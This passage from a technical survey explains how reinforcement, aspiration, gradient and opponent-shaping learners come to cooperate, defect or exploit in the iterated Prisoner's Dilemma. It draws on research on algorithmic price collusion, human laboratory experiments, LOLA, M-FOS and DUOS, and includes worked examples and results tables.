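The opposing view is that the high prices result from statistical errors. Each learner assumes the value of a move doesn't depend on what the other player is doing, and it updates its estimate only for the move it made. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) attributes the high prices to errors of this misspecified model. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) traces them to partial feedback, because learners that see the payoffs of all their options price competitively.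 Its definition of non-collusion still lets regulators identify sellers whose algorithms make such errors, as well as those whose algorithms learn something like tit for tat.

Both sides agree that the learners misjudge defection, but a firm wouldn't necessarily gain by correcting the error. Suppose one of two coupled learners at g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 starts updating both moves every round. It learns to defect, by Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem. The other learner then learns to defect too, and the corrected learner's average payoff falls from about 3.5 to about 2.1. The error is profitable as long as both firms make it, which weakens the case for dismissing it as a flaw that competition will remove.

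A stronger objection concerns timing. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two sellers change prices at random times and varied how often both changed at once. Memoryless learners set high prices when they always moved together, and nearly competitive ones when they never did. In the worked example, suppose only A can change its move after round 3. A cooperates while B is still defecting, so A's Q(C) falls to 3.26, below Q(D), and A goes back to defecting. Two learners that had been cycling between cooperation and defection defected most of the time once the researchers stopped them from moving together.

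Collusion was much more robust when the learners could see the competitor's current price. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues likewise maintain that algorithms learn genuine collusion if they explore at random, even when they update only the price they chose. That claim is disputed. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Epivent and Lambin, whose algorithms punished price rises as well as price cuts, which a cartel wouldn't do.

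How much spontaneous coupling matters therefore depends on the market. Bidders in a repeated auction all move at once, whereas shops usually change prices when their own stock or traffic changes. Western Australia has required petrol stations to update their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. Conjeaud and colleagues argue that this kind of rule makes algorithmic collusion more likely.

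## Learners that compare payoffs with an aspiration level, and human players

A memoryless Q-learner keeps an estimated value for each move. In an older and simpler account of learning from psychology, the player keeps no such estimates and only compares the latest payoff with an *aspiration level*, the payoff that counts as good enough. A payoff above that level makes the player more likely to repeat the move, and a payoff below it makes repeating the move less likely. Edward Thorndike observed this pattern in animals at the end of the 19th century and called it the law of effect. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller put it into equations in 1955.

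### The Bush–Mosteller rule

The learner needs only one number, its probability of cooperating. After each round it calculates a *stimulus*, s, which is the payoff minus the aspiration level, divided by the largest such gap the game allows. The stimulus therefore lies between −1 and 1. If x is the probability the learner gave to the move it has just made, then

new x = x + ℓ × s × (1 − x) when s is positive

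new x = x + ℓ × s × x when s is negative

where ℓ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1.

Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a version of this rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2002. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated their model with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a fixed aspiration level of 2. The largest gap between a payoff and the aspiration level is 2, so these payoffs produce stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

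Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.5 and ℓ is 0.5. If both cooperate, each has a stimulus of 0.5, and each player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The other outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Each player's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.625 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0.625 |
| Only one cooperates | 0 and 4 | 0.25 |

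Mutual defection disappoints both players, so both become more likely to cooperate. When only one player defects, both become more likely to defect, because the defector is satisfied and the cooperator is not.

### Stochastic collusion

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, so each round of it makes the next more likely. Two dissatisfied players who keep changing their moves can by chance cooperate for several rounds in a row and then continue to do so. Macy and Flache called this *stochastic collusion*, and their article *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning* describes it as a random walk into a self-reinforcing state.

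On average, though, the players drift away from cooperation. If both cooperate with probability p, the expected change in p per round is

ℓ × (1 − p)/2 × [(1 − p)² − 3p²]

This is zero at p = 1/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.37, positive below that and negative above it. Izquierdo and colleagues call this point a self-correcting equilibrium. Players there average 1.73 points a round, less than the 2 they aspire to, but their changes in p cancel out on average, so they move away from it only by chance.

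The learning rate determines how much luck the learners need. Each round of mutual cooperation closes a fraction ℓ/2 of the gap between p and 1. The next table shows the unbroken run of mutual cooperation needed to raise p from 0.37 to 0.9, and the results of the 1,000 games that Izquierdo and colleagues simulated at each rate.

| ℓ | Joint cooperations needed in a row | Chance of such a run | Simulated games |
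|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 | About 1 in 340 | Nearly all at almost certain cooperation after 512 rounds |
| 1/16 | 59 | About 1 in 10¹⁹ | Still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds |

The run doesn't have to be unbroken, but setbacks are large. At p = 0.8, a lone defection takes away eight times as much as one joint cooperation adds, whatever the learning rate. Fast learners succeed because they can get through this risky range in a few rounds. Once they reach p = 0.9, there is a 44% chance that neither ever defects again.

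Izquierdo and colleagues proved earlier that if the aspiration level lies between P and R, a pair that makes no errors eventually settles on mutual cooperation at any learning rate ℓ. The learning rate therefore changes only how long this takes, but slow learners take so long that someone who watched them for two million rounds would wrongly conclude that they never learn to cooperate.

Accidental moves make cooperation less secure, and aspiration learners do better without them. Q-learners with a one-round memory, by contrast, can escape defection with the help of such noise. At a learning rate of ℓ = 0.5, an error rate of one in a thousand occasionally breaks up cooperation between aspiration learners, but the pair soon recovers. At ℓ = 0.25, the pair usually spends a long time with a cooperation probability around 0.37 before recovering.

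Errors damage cooperation more when players' aspiration level is low. At an aspiration level of 0.5, below the payoff for mutual defection, either mutual defection or mutual cooperation can last. Without errors, pairs that started at p = 0.9 ended in cooperation about 70% of the time. With rare errors, the simulations indicate that only mutual defection lasts, because a single accidental defection disrupts cooperation, while a player who accidentally cooperates during mutual defection earns 0 and becomes more likely to defect. Memoryless Q-learners whose exploration falls to zero end up defecting for the same reason.

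### An aspiration level that moves

With a fixed aspiration level, the researcher decides in advance which outcomes will satisfy the players. In Masuda and Nakamura's *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2011), the level instead follows the player's experience:

new aspiration = old aspiration + h × (payoff − old aspiration)

The rate h is a second learning rate that sets how quickly the player gets used to its payoffs. Masuda and Nakamura also replaced the stimulus with tanh[β(payoff − aspiration)], where β is the player's sensitivity and tanh keeps the stimulus between −1 and 1.

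This makes the player react much more strongly. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level starts at the average, 2.25. At β = 3, one round of mutual cooperation raises the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.99. Under Macy and Flache's formula it would rise to only 0.64, even at the highest learning rate. A player with a high β plays almost exactly like Pavlov as long as its aspiration level stays between 1 and 3.

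Two such players cooperated in most rounds when β was above about 2.7 and h was low to intermediate. A hundred rounds were enough to produce this result, and it weakened only somewhat when 10% of moves were errors. Macy and Flache's formula with a moving aspiration level produced much less cooperation.

The update rule shows why h can't be too high. Suppose both players have cooperated for so long that their aspiration levels are 3, and one defects by accident. The exploited player gets 0, and its aspiration level falls to 3 × (1 − h). In the next round both defect and get 1. The exploited player returns to cooperation only if its aspiration level is above that payoff. At h = 0.3 the level is 2.1, so both players go back to cooperating. At h = 0.8 it is 0.6, so the exploited player goes on defecting.

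When h was below about 0.03, the aspiration level barely adjusted in 1,000 rounds, so the outcome depended on where it started. Players whose aspiration level started between P and R cooperated like Pavlov, and the others cooperated little. The best combination is therefore a strategy that changes quickly and an aspiration level that changes slowly, but still fast enough to adjust within the length of the game.

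### Contests with other strategies

Masuda and Nakamura also matched their learner, with h = 0.3 and β = 3, against fixed strategies. It earned more than 4.5 points a round by exploiting unconditional cooperators. Against always defect it earned about 1 point, the most possible, because its aspiration level fell until defecting was satisfactory. A fixed Pavlov player would cooperate every other round there and earn 0.5. Against tit for tat the learner earned about 2.5 points, less than the 3 available from steady cooperation.

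They then put 25 learners into a population of about 2,600 players, in which all the others used fixed rules with a one-round memory. Players copied those who scored higher. The learners took over in both of the runs they present. These are only two runs, with values of h and β already known to work well, and no new strategies could arise after the start.

Tanabe and Masuda (2012) let the learning rate evolve in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*. Each of 500 players inherited a starting aspiration level and a learning rate, h, both of which could mutate slightly. The payoffs were 5, 4, 2 and 0. At first nobody learned, and everyone's aspiration level was so low that they were satisfied with the results of defecting and never stopped.

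Without learning, such a population kept defecting, because a lone Pavlov player did worse than the defectors around it. With learning, average h passed 0.1 after roughly 26,000 generations. Learners that met each other could escape mutual defection and benefit from doing so. Inherited aspiration levels then rose slowly, and after some 376,000 generations their average passed P, so that players behaved like Pavlov from the start. When learning carried a fitness penalty, h fell again afterwards. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which learning first finds a useful behaviour and evolution then makes it innate.

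The escape from defection needs both errors and a low h. Two defectors become content with 2 points, so nothing changes until one cooperates by accident. The other gets 5, its aspiration level rises, and the next 2 points disappoint it. It then tries cooperating while the first player defects. The pair reaches cooperation only if both aspiration levels are now above 2, which requires

(1 − h)² > (P − S)/(T − P)

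With these payoffs, h must be below 0.184. The same formula gives a limit of 0.5 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and about 0.29 for the transition learners' payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

### Do people learn this way?

In experiments where people play several neighbours at once, players tend to cooperate when many of their neighbours cooperated in the last round, but mainly if they also cooperated in that round themselves. Researchers call this *moody conditional cooperation*. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) found that only one of the evolutionary processes it compared, the one based on reinforcement learning, made this behaviour stable.

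An aspiration learner can behave this way without seeing what its neighbours do. Cooperative neighbours raise its payoff, which leads it to repeat its last move, whether that was cooperation or defection. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* reproduced the pattern with simulated aspiration learners on a grid, in games of 25 rounds. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) fitted such models to human play. Learners without information about their neighbours' choices explained that play about as well as an explicit moody rule, so these data can't show whether people use such learning or the rule.

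In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder studied two-player games using a much larger dataset, with 232,298 choices by 2,612 people in 161 laboratory sessions. In each session people played a series of repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Their behaviour within a game was very regular.

| After | Share who cooperated next |
|---|---|
| CC | 96.6% |
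| CD | 30.6% |
| DC | 33.2% |
| DD | 5.2% |
| Start of a new game | 47.1% |

These shares hardly varied with the payoffs, the discount factor or experience, but the opening move did. The model therefore confines learning to the first round of each game and keeps the later responses fixed.

Before their first game, people's opening move depends on a *margin*, the amount by which γ exceeds

[(T − R) + (P − S)] / (T − S)

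At this value of γ, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect would do equally well by playing either. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this value is 2/3, and Meylahn and Schäfer's critical discount factor for Q-learners that don't explore is 2.

The chance of opening with cooperation is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −0.27 + 1.29 × margin + experience

Experience starts at 0. After each game, the player adds 0.18 times its total payoff to its experience if it opened with cooperation and subtracts that amount if it opened with defection. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. In effect, the player is an aspiration learner whose aspiration level is fixed at the payoff for mutual defection.

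In a game with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and −2 on that scale and a γ of 0.8, the margin is zero and a new player opens with cooperation 43.3% of the time. After a five-round game of mutual cooperation, this rises to 65.6%. If the player instead exploits the partner once and both then defect four times, it falls to 30.6%. Because the total payoff counts, 20 rounds of mutual cooperation would raise it to about 97%. This fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more after games that happen to run long.

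### How well the model predicts

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted average cooperation in each session from the game's rules and the number and length of its games, without using any of that session's choices. In a harder test, they predicted sessions whose margins lay outside the range used to fit the model. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Method | Other sessions | Other ranges of margin |
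|---|---|---|
| The same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Regression on the margin alone | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| First-round learning | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The model's advantage over machine learning in the middle column is not statistically significant. Its main strength is that its predictions carry over better to unfamiliar games.

It also predicts that groups of identical people can end up cooperating at very different rates. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 for 10,000 games at a margin of 0.11. Average cooperation ranged from 0% to 79% across the middle 90% of groups. In an experiment with only a few sessions at such a margin, chance differences could therefore look like effects of the design.

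Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, also modelled the opening move separately, using 168,386 decisions. Besides experience, communication can influence this move. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated games against ChatGPT, which nearly always opened with cooperation. People opened with cooperation in 50–65% of games when they couldn't chat with ChatGPT, and in 85–93% when they could chat throughout.

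### Learning in every round

All the other learners described so far adjust their estimates or strategy during play with one partner. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested a version of their model that does something similar, learning separately after CC, CD, DC and DD. Its typical error was 11.8 points, compared with 11.7 for the simpler model. Adding a flexible aspiration level didn't help either. Models in which people learn which whole strategy to use, such as tit for tat or always defect, did worse, with errors of 13.2 and 13.8.

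People may have little reason to learn more than an opening move. In simulations against players who behave like those in the data, the best strategy without learning earned 43.6 points per session. Learning in the first round raised this to 54.3, and learning in every round raised it only to 55.4. The opening move largely decides how a game goes, because people nearly always repeat CC and DD.

People cooperated only 5% of the time after DD, which conflicts with the models in which learners arrive at Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after DD. Their behaviour is closer to grim trigger with some forgiveness after CD and DC. Transition learners, Q-learners and sensitive aspiration learners may describe software well, but most laboratory subjects don't leave mutual defection as these learners do, and mainly start again with someone else.

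The experiments don't rule out that people learn in every round. Adding this learning to the model neither improved nor noticeably worsened the predictions, and the data are averages over many people. The games were also short, with a median of 6.7 rounds per game across sessions, whereas the Q-learners in the simulations often stay with one partner for millions of rounds. A single long relationship has only one opening move, so the first-round model would allow no learning in it. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) cites evidence that people who interact repeatedly with the same partners base their choices on what they expect those partners to do. A learner that predicts its partner's moves may therefore be a better model of long relationships than one that only reacts to payoffs.

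## Gradient learners with equal and unequal learning rates

A gradient learner shifts its strategy in the direction that raises its long-run payoff fastest, whereas an aspiration learner reacts to its latest payoff. The gradient learner's learning rate κ scales each step. Two gradient learners usually end up defecting against each other, but in a large population the outcome can depend on how much the learning rates vary. Wolfe and Plotkin describe how this variation leads to cooperation even though each agent tries to raise only its own payoff.

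### When cooperating more pays

A strategy in this model consists of two probabilities of cooperating. *Reciprocity*, p, applies after the other player has cooperated, and *forgiveness*, q, applies after it has defected. Tit for tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and always defect has p = q = 0. The model cannot represent Pavlov because Pavlov also depends on the player's own last move.

Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. If player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds and player 2 in a share x₂, player 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round on average. Player 2's share depends on player 1's:

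x₂ = q₂ + (p₂ − q₂) × x₁

Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference p − q a player's *degree of reciprocity*, written r. Each extra cooperation by player 1 costs c and brings r₂ extra cooperations in return, which are worth br₂. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

p₂ − q₂ > c/b

Suppose b is 1 and c is 1/2. Against an opponent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, a player who cooperates ten more times loses 5 points and gains 7. If p is 0.6 instead, the player still loses 5 but gains only 4.

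The threshold decides whether a learner moves towards cooperation or away from it. Rearranging the paper's formulas gives the size of the step:

change in p₁ = κ × (br₂ − c) × x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

change in q₁ = κ × (br₂ − c) × (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The changes in p₁ and q₁ have the same sign. Their relative size depends on how often the opponent cooperates, because p₁ matters only after the opponent has cooperated and q₁ only after it has defected. The term 1 − r₁r₂ makes the steps larger when both players reciprocate strongly, since each cooperation then prompts further cooperation from both sides.

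In a population, each agent averages these changes over all its opponents, then all agents take a single step at the same time. Wolfe and Plotkin keep p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes.

### Two populations that differ only in their learning rates

The main simulations have 2,500 agents with random starting values of p and q, and c/b is 1/2. In one population, every agent has a learning rate κ of 0.2. In the other, the rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average is the same. Only the starting values are random.

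With equal learning rates, all agents end up always defecting and earn almost nothing. With unequal rates, they approach generous tit for tat, with p close to 1 and q close to 0.5. They then earn about 0.499 points a round, compared with 0.4995 if everyone always cooperated.

In both populations, the average degree of reciprocity starts at zero, far below c/b, so every agent lowers both p and q. Fast learners reach the lowest possible forgiveness first, and from then on they defect almost all the time.

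An agent's p falls in proportion to how often its opponents cooperate, so once nearly all of them defect, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Suppose a learner with κ = 0.01 still has p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 by then. Its q reaches the minimum after 100 more steps, but its p falls by only about 0.0005. A faster learner would have lost much of its reciprocity earlier, while many opponents were still cooperating.

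When all the agents have reached the lowest q, the population with equal rates has the higher average p. The population with unequal rates has more agents playing always defect, but it also has a higher maximum p, and its few highly reciprocal agents later bring back cooperation.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at that point. Agents from the population with unequal rates still reached generous tit for tat after all switching to the same low rate. Agents from the population with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to unequal rates. Unequal learning rates therefore have their effect during the early fall in forgiveness.

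### How a few reciprocal agents pull the others up

At the lowest q, each opponent pushes an agent's p up or down by an amount proportional to

(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

The table gives this amount for b = 1 and c = 1/2.

| Opponent's degree of reciprocity | Agent with r = 0 | Agent with r = 0.5 | Agent with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
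| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 21.1 |

A defector pushes every agent down by the same amount. A highly reciprocal opponent has little effect on a defector but a very large effect on another highly reciprocal agent. If the rest of the population always defects, an agent with r = 0.9 raises its p once about 2.3% of the population is like it, while an agent that always defects would need about 40%. A small group can therefore become more reciprocal while most of the population is still defecting, which explains why the maximum matters more than the average.

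The paper's first theorem uses this to derive two tests of the distribution of p at the lowest q. The first adds up the pushes in the way most favourable to cooperation. If the total is still negative, every agent's p falls, and the population reaches always defect in a finite number of steps. The second checks only whether p is rising for an agent that always defects. If it is, every other agent's p is rising too, and the whole population would reach tit for tat if q stayed at its minimum. Both tests hold for any mix of learning rates.

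The theorem doesn't predict the outcome of either simulation, because neither population met either condition when it reached the lowest q. The population with equal rates met the condition for always defect by step 1,900. The population with spread rates left the lowest q before it met the condition for tit for tat, so the evidence for its path to cooperation comes from the simulation.

### From tit for tat to generous tit for tat

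Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes cooperate only half the time. Each would gain by forgiving more, since its opponent's degree of reciprocity is well above c/b. The most reciprocal agents therefore raise q, which also speeds up learning in the other agents. An agent with p = 1 and q = 0.2 cooperates with a defector in about 20% of rounds, whereas a strict tit-for-tat player hardly ever does. The defector's p then affects many more rounds, and p starts to rise when only about 1% of the population is this forgiving.

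The table follows the population with spread rates.

| Learning step | State of the population |
|---|---|
| Early steps | Forgiveness falls to its minimum, fast learners first |
| Until about 4,500 | All agents are unforgiving, and the reciprocal ones raise p |
| 5,800 | All agents have the highest p, and q averages 0.41 |
| 25,000 | All but one have the highest p, most with q near 0.5 |

Forgiveness stops rising when p − q falls to c/b, which here means a q of about 0.5. A generous tit-for-tat player then gives every opponent the same payoff. An opponent who always defects receives 1 point in half the rounds, while one who always cooperates receives 1 point in every round but loses 0.5 by cooperating. Both average 0.5 points per round, so no opponent can gain by changing its strategy. By the second theorem, this is the only distribution of strategies at the highest p in which no agent has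 a reason to change its q.

The approach is very slow because the possible gains shrink as the population gets closer. At step 25,000, one agent was still exploiting the others, with p = 0.68 and q = 0.999. To see where this would lead, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a weighted sample of 125 agents for ten billion more steps, with learning rates a hundred times higher. By the end, the exploiting agent had p = 0.999 and q = 0.502, and the others had q close to 0.499.

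### Recovery from a disturbance

Generous tit for tat is a resting point, but a tiny change can move a population away from it. If every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, each agent's degree of reciprocity drops just below c/b. Cooperating then no longer benefits anyone, so all the agents start to lower both p and q.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal rates can't recover from such a shift, as long as κb is at most (1 − c/b)². The simulations meet this condition, since κb is 0.2 and the limit is 0.25. The agents all have the same strategy and learning rate, so they keep moving together and their degree of reciprocity never rises back to c/b. In a simulation with 250 agents, raising everyone's q by one millionth sent the population back to the lowest forgiveness, from which it must end in defection.

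When learning rates differ, the agents separate after the first step. The slow learners again keep a high p while the others' p falls, and the population returns to generous tit for tat. In 500 tests, Wolfe and Plotkin shifted a random share of the agents by random amounts of up to 0.01. Populations with unequal rates always regained the highest p, and those with equal rates never did. The proof covers only the case in which all agents shift by the same amount, so the evidence for this broader result comes from the simulations.

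### Population size, payoffs and noise

Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, running 25 populations at each setting. They varied the ratio of benefit to cost and the spread of the learning rates, which ranged from all agents having a rate of 0.2 to half having 0.01 and half having 0.39.

A higher benefit-to-cost ratio made cooperation more common. At some intermediate ratios, populations cooperated only if their learning rates varied enough, and at the lowest ratios they didn't cooperate however much the rates varied. Outcomes were mixed in populations of 10 agents but depended almost entirely on the settings in populations of 1,000. The number of highly reciprocal agents who survive the early fall depends on a few random starting strategies in a small population, but hardly varies between runs in a large one.

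Noise can also lead to cooperation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random amount to every update, a population with equal learning rates also approached generous tit for tat. Noise probably works much as unequal learning rates do, by keeping the agents' strategies different from one another. Chance also helped Barfuss and Meylahn's Q-learners escape defection.

The result also requires some highly reciprocal agents at the start, because variation in learning rates can preserve reciprocity but can't create it. It assumes that agents know exactly how a small change in their strategy would affect their payoff against everyone else. Real learners would have to estimate this from a sample of opponents, and Wolfe and Plotkin don't know how errors in these estimates would affect the outcome.

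### Two gradient learners

Two learners playing only each other have no large group to preserve reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs with equal learning rates and some noise. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs had fallen below 5% cooperation. The other 1.1% stayed close to full cooperation.

The c/b threshold may explain why so few pairs cooperated. A randomly drawn strategy has p − q above the threshold of 1/2 with probability 1/8, so both players in a pair start above it with probability 1/64, or 1.6%. This is close to the share that cooperated. In the other pairs, at least one player has an incentive from the start to cooperate less.

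This test leaves open whether unequal rates could help a pair. In about 22% of random pairs, exactly one player starts above the threshold. If that player learned slowly, its partner might become reciprocal before the first player stopped reciprocating. Demekas and colleagues' transition learners suffer when their rates differ because they have to cooperate in the same round. Gradient learners shift their probabilities gradually, so they don't have this problem. The pairs also had much less noise than the noisy populations, so the two tests differ in more than the number of players.

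With other payoffs, two gradient learners can settle into a lasting unequal relationship. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) studied pairs whose strategies have the same two probabilities. These learners also climb the payoff gradient, but more slowly as a probability gets close to 0 or 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most unequal stable outcome is as follows.

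| | Exploiter | Exploited player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperation | 3/8 | Always |
| Cooperates after defection | Never | 5/9 |
| Share of rounds in which it cooperates | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Average payoff | 3.25 | 1.17 |

The exploiter earns more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, and the exploited player earns slightly more than the 1 point from mutual defection. Neither player has a reason to change its strategy. Each time the exploited player withholds cooperation, it gains 1.25 points on average, but the exploiter then cooperates 3/8 less often, so the exploited player loses 3/8 × 3.33 = 1.25 points.

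Small differences at the start determine whether this happens. In one example, R is 3.25, player 1 starts with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and player 2 starts with the same p.

| Player 2's starting q | Final outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.25 | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 0.65 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.70 | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

Stable exploitation requires T − R > P − S, meaning that defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. It therefore cannot occur in Wolfe and Plotkin's game, where both gains equal c, or with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, where both equal 1.

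Fujimoto and Kaneko also let one player learn up to 30 times as fast as the other. The set of stable outcomes stayed the same, because the learning rate multiplies the whole gradient and a gradient of zero remains zero. The rates can still change the players' path, and so which outcome they reach. The same holds for Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, where always defect and generous tit for tat are resting points at any learning rates.

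### Allowing for the opponent's next step

The learners so far treat the opponent's strategy as fixed when they calculate a step. Jakob Foerster and colleagues removed that assumption in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a method known as LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner, which this literature calls a *naive learner*, raises

V₁(s₁, s₂)

where V₁ is its payoff and s₁ and s₂ are the two strategies. A LOLA agent raises

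V₁(s₁, s₂ + κ′ × the opponent's payoff gradient)

The agent chooses its strategy s₁ based on the payoff it would get after the opponent's next learning step. The opponent's gradient depends on s₁, so the agent can influence that step. Researchers call this influence *opponent shaping*. *COLA* (2022) defines the *look-ahead rate* κ′ as the learning rate that the agent assumes its opponent has.

Suppose b is 1, c is 1/2, and both players have p = 0.7 and q = 0.3. Each player's degree of reciprocity is 0.4, which is below the threshold. Two naive learners would each lower p and q by 0.06κ, so both would cooperate less. If player 1 instead had p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, its degree of reciprocity would be 0.6, and player 2's next step would raise both of its probabilities by about 0.07κ. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent takes this benefit into account, so it has a reason to become more like tit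 for tat.

Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit for tat in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, while independent learners kept defecting. The result surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected results from AI research. In the original paper, Foerster and colleagues concluded that differentiating through the opponent's update was crucial for reciprocity to emerge.

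LOLA is inconsistent when two LOLA agents play each other, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Each then expects to shape the other without adapting in return, which later researchers called "arrogant" behaviour. This behaviour can move the pair away from resting points where naive learners would stay.

### How far to look ahead

The look-ahead rate needn't equal the opponent's real learning rate. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested different look-ahead rates while holding the real rate at 1. The main experiment used a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. Each agent could predict how the other would respond to it and base its move on that prediction, so it could cooperate on condition that the other did. The agents updated their strategies 1,000 times, and Hutter repeated each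 setting 100 times.

With a look-ahead rate far below the real one, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. Mutual cooperation became almost certain at about three times the real rate. It was less likely at higher rates but remained the most common outcome. The table gives the average final payoff when both agents had the same look-ahead rate, with mutual cooperation worth 30.

| Look-ahead rate, as a multiple of the real rate | Average payoff |
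|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 29.0 |
| 30 | 23.9 |

If the rate is too low, the agent sees hardly any effect of its own strategy on the opponent's learning. If it is too high, the agent assumes the opponent will move far in its current direction, although that direction would change along the way. The figure of three is approximate because Hutter tested only seven values, each about three times the one before.

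In the iterated game, with a discount factor of 0.99, mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome when the look-ahead rate was roughly 1 to 10 times the real rate. The pattern is similar to that in the single-round game with prediction, but the near-certain cooperation at a factor of three was a result for the single-round game.

Hutter also asked whether designers would compete to give their agents ever higher look-ahead rates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they would have little reason to, because an agent with a rate of 3 earned no more on average than its partner with a rate of 1, and cooperation between them was stable. In Chicken, the same mismatch gave the agent with the higher rate 33 points and its partner about 10.

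### Methods that don't assume an opponent's learning rate

Later methods avoid guessing the opponent's step. One approach, which began with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) in 2022, treats the whole learning process as a game in which each move is a complete strategy. The agent learns which sequence of strategies earns most while the opponent keeps updating. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts this long horizon with LOLA's short one and studies opponent shaping for agents built on language models. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), the agents read long histories of play, which contain information about how the other player learns, and need no derivative of its update.

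M-FOS and related methods still require a slow learner that shapes a fast learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this division. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that predict the next item in a series and can adapt to what they have seen so far without changing their weights. Each agent learns quickly by adapting to its opponent within a game of 100 rounds, and slowly as training changes its weights between games.

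Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half their games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy with a one-round memory. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate under two different training algorithms. When the researchers told the agents who their opponent was, or left out the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

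They explain this in three stages and tested each one separately. An agent that meets many strategies learns to identify its opponent and play the best reply. This makes it vulnerable to *extortion*, in which the other player rewards cooperation just enough to encourage more of it while taking the larger share. A second agent, trained only against this adaptive agent, learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they moved towards mutual cooperation.

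On this account, adapting quickly is a weakness against a slower learner but a necessary step towards cooperation between similar agents. Cooperation also depends on which agents they train with, since the same agents defect if they train only with each other.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses training to find the learning rule itself. After every 20-round match, a small neural network receives a summary of what the agent saw and how much it earned, and outputs how much to change the agent's chance of cooperating in each game state. There is therefore no fixed learning rate. The agent never sees its opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule.

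Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's payoff over 100 matches, initially against a mixture of copies of itself, naive learners and two nearly constant strategies. They then tested the resulting method, DUOS, over 50 matches.

| Opponent | DUOS cooperates | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, at the end | 16.4% of rounds | 92.9% of rounds |
| Copy of itself, in the final rounds | 99.8% | 99.8% |

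DUOS exploits the naive learner by changing its strategy over time. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final strategy in place from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

They also held a tournament. DUOS had the highest average payoff in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. The next table rescales the average payoffs so that the best entrant scores 1 and the worst 0, separately for games against other entrants and games between copies of the same entrant.

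| Method | Against other methods | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LOLA, with an estimate of the opponent's strategy | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.01 |
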